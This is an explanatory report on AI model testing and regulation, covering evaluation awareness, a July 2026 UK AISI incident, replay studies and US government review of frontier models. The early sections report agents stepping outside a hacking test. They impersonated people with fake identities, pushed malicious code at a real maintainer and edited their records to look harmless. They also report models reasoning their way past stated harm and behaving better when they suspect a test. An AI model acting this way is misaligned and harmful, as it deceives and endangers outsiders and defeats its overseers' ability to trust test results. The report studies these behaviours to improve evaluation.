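Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most in tests of how a model chooses to behave. A model that notices a hacking test may still try its best, but one that notices a test of honesty may be more honest than usual. Employees also behave better during an inspection, but drug trials don't have this problem because a liver's response to a drug doesn't depend on whether the patient is in a trial.

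AI agents can easily recognise test environments. In April 2026 AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Although staff tried to hide the clues, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Developers have started to measure the problem. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects figures Anthropic published about its own models. Reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated the situation as a test and this affected a significant choice. They found strong evidence of this in 43% of test records for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for the older Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether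 awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need to know this before deciding how far to discount the results.

### The July 2026 incident

On July 28, 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been running a routine hacking test, in which AI agents tried to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run the test 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full ability.

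In ten of the 122 runs, agents went outside the test and acted against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

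In several runs, the institute's instructions wrongly suggested that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, and the institute had failed to tell the agents not to deceive people. But agents also went beyond their limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute learned about this behavior from its network security, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. A score sheet that recorded only whether the agent found the protected data would not have shown it. Testers therefore have good reason to keep full records and look for more than the result they planned to measure, as doctors do when they record every symptom a patient reports during a drug trial.

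### What the replay changed, and what stayed the same

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas," as if they were part of the exercise. If the model had made an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tested this by replaying the incident with different information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

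A model can hold only so much text at once, so during long jobs the agent software periodically has it summarize its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took one of these summaries, from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

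They had the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the internet so that nobody could get hurt. Working from the same summaries, they separately asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, or 225 times per model.

Once the summary included about four of the extra facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But even with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs with that section.

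Other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in only three models. A regulator that relied on interviewing a model would therefore have to standardize the questions, and could still get answers that did not match the model's behavior.

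Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. It also took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, but the date was correct. All the bad reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they did not have the training records needed to check this.

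To see whether the problem extended beyond this one incident, they generated 100 different simulated hacking challenges and checked whether eight models would attack an outsider to get past an obstacle. They also read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, to see why it held back when it did.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back |
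|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

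GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero in the table, but the two results mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if the job were easier or if a developer gave it better tools. Opus 5.5 usually wrote that an attack would be wrong. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model wrote so much that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more room.

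Another weakness is that the researchers used Opus 5, one of the eight models they were testing, both to run the simulations and to classify the results. An official standard would need to address this, perhaps by having people or another company's model check a sample of the results.

### What good behavior in a test can show

By the rule of three, no attacks in 300 runs means that Opus 5.5's true attack rate in these simulations is probably below 1%. The runs were three attempts at each of 100 challenges, so if the model tends to do the same thing every time it sees a challenge, the limit is closer to 3%. Either figure would be reassuring if the model behaved the same way in real use.

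But the newer Anthropic models, which attacked least, also suspected most often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or were just better at spotting the test.

A hypothetical model attacks in 60% of runs when it believes the task is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it spots half the tests, it will attack in about 90 of 300 test runs. If it spots 99% of them, it will attack in about two. If it spots them all, it will never attack in testing but will still attack 60% of the time in ordinary use. More test runs would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

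A test can also exaggerate the danger. A model that believes everything around it is fake may attack because it thinks no one can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tools' results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of the main replay for the same reason.

They nevertheless recommend that testers take bad behavior seriously even when a model's output states that it is in a simulation, because such statements also appear in real use. OpenAI found them in 0.76% of the traffic it studied from real work inside the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error let the models break into real systems.

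So a reviewer can learn more from bad behavior than from good. An attack in a realistic test shows that the model is capable of it and will sometimes do it. A clean record is informative only if the reviewer has reason to think that the model did not recognize the test. Testers can help by reporting how often a model voiced suspicion and how it behaved when it did not, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. That strengthens the case that Casper and colleagues made in 2024 for letting testers look inside the model.

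More realistic tests would help too, but they can be dangerous. UK AISI's July test was realistic partly because the agents used the real internet, which is also how they reached real people. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is building tighter controls. Each control makes accidents less likely but may give the next model another clue that it is being tested.

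### How close each field is to an agreed test

Tests for the three dangers that governments worry about most are at different stages of development. The table compares them by the layers of a test standard and gives the main reason to doubt a reassuring result.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | Whether an agent completes a defined attack | Expert knowledge, or how far a model helps novices | Whether an agent breaks its limits in invented situations |
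| What varies between tests | Computing budget, tools, presence of defenders | Question format, choice of experts, written or laboratory work | Scenario, wording, how real it looks |
| Why a reassuring result may be wrong | The testers gave the model too little time or help | The trial was too small, or the models are out of date | The model recognized the test |
| Agreed pass mark | None | None | None |

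Cyber testing is closest to a common standard. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, so two governments can already agree on how to test one model. To create a standard, they would mainly have to set fixed rules for the amount of computing, the tools and the strength of the defenders, and publish those choices with each score. They would also have to replace the simulated networks often, since the best models now beat the hardest ones.

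Biology tests are further behind. Agencies could fairly soon standardize the virology test that companies already share, but it measures only knowledge. Agreeing on how much knowledge makes a novice dangerous will take more laboratory trials, and each one will be partly out of date when it finishes. A standard might use a quick written test for every model and run laboratory trials every year or two to check whether the written test still predicts their results.

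Loss of control is the risk furthest from having an agreed test, and a fixed test might not be desirable. If every agency used the same 100 scenarios, developers could train on them and models could learn to recognize them. Agencies might do better to agree on how to write new scenarios for each model, how to measure whether the model recognized them as tests, and what to record. Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated process to write their scenarios, so a new set for each review should be practical. Scores would be harder to compare across models, unless testers also ran an older model through each new set.

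## Government testers with their own access and their own tests

A government that tests models itself can compare them even if every developer tests differently. For example, the two developers who reported success rates of 5% and 40% had identical models. An agency that gave each model ten attempts on the same servers, with the same tools, would find them about equally dangerous, and the developers would not have to change their own tests.

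The FDA mostly judges trials that companies design, pay for and run. Repeating a trial for every new drug would be prohibitively expensive, since each one may need thousands of patients and take several years. AI tests are much easier to repeat, because a copy of a model works just like the original and testers can run many copies at once.

Giving every model the same test is still not perfectly fair. Different models work best with different prompts and tools, and a developer usually knows best which ones suit its own model. If testers built their agent software around one company's models, another company's model might score lower than it should. The testers can ask each developer for advice, but a developer that wants a low score has a reason to give bad advice.

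### How governments got access

Britain's institute was testing models before release by early February 2024. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

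On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Experts from other agencies can join in, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased.

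The public has seen only some of government testers' work, including the joint American and British tests of OpenAI's o1 and the British tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Each of these tests gave officials information they could not have gotten from the developer's own scores.

The best evidence that government testing leads developers to make changes comes from September 2025, when NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements as a result of research and evaluations that CAISI carried out with UK AISI. This kind of testing hardly needs a common standard, because a developer can fix a security hole without knowing how a rival's model would have done on the same test.

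In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. The pause was apparently partial or short, since CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that summer.

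### Access that a developer or an ally can withdraw

A tester that depends on voluntary agreements can lose its access quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White house wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies."

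The administration had reversed its position by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. American developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting their own government.

UK AISI tested Mythos 5.1 after its release, as part of its study of the July incident. It could still compare the model with others, but it had missed the chance to warn Anthropic or the public before release. A legal right of access, rather than a better test, would have prevented that.

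### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, called for a second testing system alongside CAISI's. It gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, with 60 days to set the system up. The order lists NIST's director among the officials they should consult but does not mention CAISI.

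The agencies first had to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review for that reason. CAISI can test for such dangers under its own agreements.

The agencies also had to choose a threshold on this benchmark, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides whether a model is above it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

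A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." These are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the government helps choose to receive the model early. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

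Suppose a developer wants to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1. Government testers could have it from September 1. During October, the banks and power companies could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers got access to the model. The order sets no minimum length for this second stage, so the developer could make it much shorter.

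This head start for defenders is useful even if nobody agrees on a pass mark. If a model scores above the threshold, officials know it is good at hacking, and the sensible response may be to let defenders use it first. The FDA has no real equivalent, because giving a dangerous drug to a few hospitals early would not protect anyone else from it.

The order does not state what happens if the testers find something alarming and the developer wants to go ahead anyway. Its clause ruling out mandatory licensing limits how officials can use the order, but it did not take away their other powers. The Commerce Department used such powers ten days later against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

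### The framework that the White House finished in August

The voluntary part of the system needed detailed rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House met its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller ones (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

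The public knows about the contents mainly from people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that a covered model must be closed-source (the developer does not let people download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." The NSA's classified threshold may make the definition more exact, but a company that has not seen it would have to guess whether its model is covered.

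The framework excludes open models, stating that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The government can test an open model without anyone's permission, as it did with Kimi K3, but only once everyone else can download it too, which is too late to keep it from attackers. Reviewing closed American models can still help officials prepare. The best open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so a review of a closed model also shows officials roughly what attackers will be able to download within a year.

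During the 30 days, the framework calls for storing models in high-security environments, keeping detailed logs of who uses them, and limiting employees' access. Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's staff might have to stop or cut back their use of the model while the government tests it. If she is right, the rule would address some of the risk from models that companies use internally before release. It would also give developers a good reason not to volunteer, because they use their newest models in their own research.

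Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. Testing late makes the results more relevant, since further training after a test can make a model more dangerous. But if testers find a serious problem in a nearly finished model, the developer has little time to fix it and may already have announced a launch date. An agency could avoid this trade-off by giving an early version a short test and the final version a full one.

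### What the review has done so far

The government was reviewing models before it finished the framework. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model," according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

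Accounts differ on how voluntary this is. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed explicit government approval for their lists of early customers, which they had previously chosen themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeats a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

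On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked four federal agencies for the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the review. The agencies did not produce the documents, and on September 1 the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The group argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the request was urgent because new models were already going through the secret review.

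The government first responded with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Gary Marcus, who had called for an FDA-like regulator in 2023, learned little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On October 30 the government said it had found 30 more records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government withheld them despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. But the government did provide an index describing each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes.

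| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Description in the government's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | July 31 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" |
| 1 | 7 | May 24 | Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority |
| 28 | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model |

The 28 messages show that the government had begun clearing individual customers for early access more than a month before the date on the framework. This supports CNBC's report about customer lists. It does not quite contradict the White House official, who denied approving releases, but a company that lets the government choose its first customers has given up a good deal of control over its release. The index does not show what any test found or whether a result led a company to change its model.

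The government said it withheld the records because the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists and because unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." But in August, a White House official had suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified, though officials would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. A court could eventually decide whether the government's reasons justify keeping all seven pages of the framework secret.

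### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Testers have good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A realistic hacking test may contain working methods of attack that criminals could use. If the tasks became public, developers might also train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model could then recall answers it could not have worked out. Keeping the threshold secret is useful too, because a developer that knew the exact number could train its model to score just below it.

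These reasons do not cover everything the White House has withheld. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, agrees that officials should withhold anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. He thinks they could do this with narrow restrictions while publishing the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but advocates of stricter AI rules want much the same thing. On September 9 a coalition of policy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

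UK AISI's work shows that a tester can publish a lot without giving attackers much help. Its report on Mythos Preview described the test in enough detail for readers to see why the result did not apply to a well-protected company. The institute also disclosed its own mistakes in the July incident, including its misleading instructions to the agents. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar flaw, outside researchers cannot find it.

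Secrecy also makes it hard for developers to prepare. Since 1970, a drug company has been able to read what the FDA considers a proper trial before paying for one. An AI developer that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask the government. OpenAI and Anthropic already have regular contact with officials, so this is easy for them. A smaller company may not know whom to ask or what it would be agreeing to.

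Industry sources told Semafor they worry that companies that did not get a briefing may stay out of the review because they know too little about it (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy helps big companies, which have read the rules. Some developers of open models also told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, even though the government has found nothing wrong with the open ones.

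The harm to small companies is probably limited for now, because most of them do not have models near the frontier and the framework appears to leave them alone. The harm will grow if a small company catches up, or if banks and hospitals start asking suppliers whether their models have been through the federal review.

Letting more people comment might improve the rules as well as make them fairer. In 1970 a court required the FDA to allow wider comment before it defined a proper drug trial. Three AI companies got to comment on the 2026 framework, and all three make models that it could cover. Because the framework is voluntary, the White House may not have had the same legal duty to consult, but it missed an easy way to find mistakes by not consulting more widely.

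### Who checks the NSA's test?

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no technical expert outside the process can catch an error in either step.

Liu suggests that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These are nonprofit laboratories that do long-term work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they have worked with the agencies that run the review. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the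 final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to the government's process for authorizing cloud computing services, which outside assessors examine before officials approve them.

She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. These would be easier to publish than the benchmark, because they would describe what kinds of organization qualify and contain nothing about how to attack a network. A rural hospital could then check whether it was eligible for early access. At the moment, no one can tell whether the government is choosing partners for good reasons or as a favor.

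The FDA also sets its own standards and applies them, but others can challenge it. It publishes its rules, and a company it rules against can ask for a hearing and go to court. Trump's order, like most executive orders, says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. However, an NSA designation has milder consequences than an FDA refusal because, at least officially, it leads only to a request for access.

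Liu's proposal has a precedent in the National Academy of Sciences panels that reviewed old drugs for the FDA. The panels had no product to sell, and they gave the agency expertise it lacked but left the final decision to the agency.

The research centers would be less independent than the Academy's panels, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds many of them. They could catch a badly designed test, but they might be reluctant to embarrass their sponsor. Their reports would also probably be classified. A stronger version of the proposal would let the centers report their disagreements to Congress, or have UK AISI run its own tests on a few of the same models. If the two governments ranked the models differently, each would have a reason to check its work.

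Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would go further and move the work out of the security agencies. She told Nolan that oversight should belong to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned." CAISI would be an obvious candidate, since it is part of a civilian department and has two years of experience. But the NSA knows far more about real attacks, so a civilian agency would still need its help to write a good hacking test.

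### Whether the testers have enough time, computers and people

Thirty days is short compared with the FDA's 180, but a hacking test can fit if testers have enough computing power to run several attempts at once. If a model reads and writes 1,000 tokens a second, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens, the limit in UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview, takes about 28 hours. If every attempt fails, testers need 59 of them to be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below 5%.

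| Tokens per attempt | Copies running at once | Time for 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 68 days |
| 100 million | 10 | 7 days |
| 1 billion | 10 | 69 days |
| 1 billion | 30 | 23 days |

With one copy of the model, the testers would run out of time even at the lower token limit, but with 30 copies they could allow ten times as many tokens and still finish in the month. The number of copies therefore matters as much as the number of days, yet the order does not state who should supply the computers. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, it can speed up or slow down the review. The government could run the model instead, but it would need secure hardware powerful enough for the world's largest models.

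Testing can't be fully automated, because somebody has to check the records of each attempt for cheating. A test that finishes on day 23 leaves a week to check the records, write up the results and tell the developer what to fix.

Thirty days is far too short for some other tests, such as a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices with virus work. To get that kind of evidence, a government could test a similar older model in advance or continue testing after release, which CAISI's agreements allow. Testing after release works reasonably well for a closed model, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it.

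Whether government testers have enough staff and money is harder to judge. NIST announced how many evaluations CAISI had completed, but not their cost or how many staff did them. The Congressional Research Service warns that Trump's order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have to build the benchmark.

The government has also split the experts it does have. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A range of officials will take part in each review, with no single office in charge. That could bring in more kinds of knowledge, but a developer might have to explain the same model to several agencies, and each agency might assume another had checked for a particular danger.

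Testing also creates risks, which grow with the number of models the government handles. Testers often work with models whose safeguards are off, and the July incident at UK AISI showed that such models can reach real people when the controls around them are weak. The Congressional Research Service says that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers. High-security storage and access logs should help with both problems, but running them takes skilled staff, who may be the same people the government needs to design the tests.

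## Deciding without a pass mark, before and after release

Even when testers have enough time, computers and staff, nobody has agreed how to act on the score they produce. Officials still have to decide whether the developer can release the model. They may let a dangerous model through or hold back a safe one, and the case for review depends on how often they make each mistake and how much harm it does.

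### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a government reviews every frontier model. Each model has a chance p of being seriously dangerous. If it is, the review has a chance s of catching it, which averts a loss of L. If the model is safe, the review has a chance f of blocking it anyway, which deprives people of benefits worth B. Every model also has to wait for its review, and the delay costs D. On average, review does more good than harm if

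p × s × L > D + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the harm that review prevents. The right side is the loss from delaying every model plus the loss from blocking safe ones.

The table uses invented figures in arbitrary units. One model in 100 is dangerous (p = 0.01). Catching a dangerous model averts a loss of 1,000, wrongly blocking a safe one causes a loss of 20, and the delay causes a loss of 2.

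| Review | s | f | Harm averted | Cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half of dangerous models | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 3.98 | Yes |
| Catches a fifth of them | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.98 | No |
| Catches half, but often blocks safe models | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 7.94 | No |
| Blocks everything | 1 | 1 | 10 | 21.8 | No |
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |

With these figures, review is worthwhile only if it distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, which is harder without agreed standards. A tester who gives a model too few attempts or weak tools will overlook some dangers, which lowers s. An official who sees an alarming score without knowing what it means may block a safe model, which raises f.

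Nobody knows the values of p and L, because the worst harms have no track record. But the formula helps explain why people disagree. If review catches half of dangerous models, it is worthwhile once about 0.8% of models are dangerous. If it catches a fifth, the threshold rises to about 2%. Someone who believes that 3% of models are dangerous should want review even with poor tests, while someone who believes the figure is 0.5% should oppose both versions. The formula leaves out deterrence and what governments learn from testing, so it somewhat understates the benefits.

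Drug regulators have a conventional pass mark for whether a drug works. Companies usually design a trial to have a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective and a 10% or 20% chance of missing one that works. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls these numbers arbitrary because they are set without regard to how serious each mistake would be or how promising the drug looked beforehand. An agreed pass mark can therefore be the wrong one. Still, in the example, a review that caught 95% of dangerous AI models and blocked 20% of safe ones would easily be worthwhile, averting losses of 9.5 while causing losses of 5.96.

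The right pass mark also depends on what a test costs the company. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company breaks even on testing an ineffective drug that has a 5% chance of passing by luck. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends setting the chance of a lucky pass at about a quarter of that break-even point, or 1.25% in this example, to discourage companies from submitting large numbers of ineffective drugs. An AI developer can rerun many tests overnight for very little money, so a regulator would have to make an AI test much harder to pass by luck or limit how many times a developer could try.

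### Five ways to decide

Without a pass mark, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof, because that side loses when the evidence is thin.

The simplest method is to let a qualified official read all the evidence and decide, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The law determines who has the burden of proof, and in Kelsey's case it was the company. An official can consider evidence that the people who write standards didn't anticipate. But two reviewers may reach different answers, and if they don't publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was sound or motivated by a grudge.

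A regulator can also compare a new model with those already on sale. The developer then has to show that its model gives attackers little they don't already have. This requires only a test that officials can run on both models, not an agreement about how much danger is acceptable. The weakness of this approach is that small increases in danger can add up. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last and a regulator accepts every one as "about the same," the tenth will be 2.6 times as dangerous as the original model. Comparing every new model with the same old one would prevent this, but the regulator would then have to decide how much of an increase is too much.

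In a safety case, the developer argues, with evidence, that its model is safe enough for a stated use, and bears the burden of proof at every step. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 roughly took this form. The company conceded that the underlying model could help with serious cyberattacks and that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. It argued that its safeguards would make attacks slow and costly enough for it to catch them, and cited more than 1,000 hours of outside testing that had produced no universal jailbreak. A reviewer could then look for the weakest step, and might question the jailbreak evidence because UK AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. But the developer chooses the argument, so the reviewer has to be good enough to notice what is missing, and somebody still has to decide whether "slow and costly" is enough.

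Staged release lets a few trusted customers use a model before the public does. The developer has to justify each expansion, but it can use what it learned from the previous stage. Staged release also reduces the losses that review causes, because some people benefit from the model while officials are still deciding. Suppose it cuts the loss from delay in the example from 2 to 1 and the loss from a wrong block from 20 to 5. The total loss falls from 3.98 to about 1.5, and even the review that catches only a fifth of dangerous models becomes worthwhile. However, trusted customers rarely misuse a model, so a first stage without incidents is better evidence that the model won't cause accidents than that nobody will misuse it.

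Finally, a government can let the developer go ahead unless officials object in time. The 1938 drug law worked this way, with a 60-day limit. A deadline prevents long delays, but a developer can exploit it by handing over data late. The government can pause the deadline until the developer has supplied all the data, as Kelsey in effect did.

These methods work better together. A regulator could ask for a safety case, check it by running the same tests on an older model, and let trusted customers start using the new model during the review. In June 2026 the US government relied mainly on officials' judgment, and only after the model was on sale.

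### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, though it reported that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

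Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labeled it a supply chain risk, a label never before given to an American business. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a newer dispute over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. According to the *Washington Post*, officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

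On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials during a conversation about something else that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

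Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness." A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both models and would not explain the threat. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

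At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatening civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed restricting, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

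US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationalities. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

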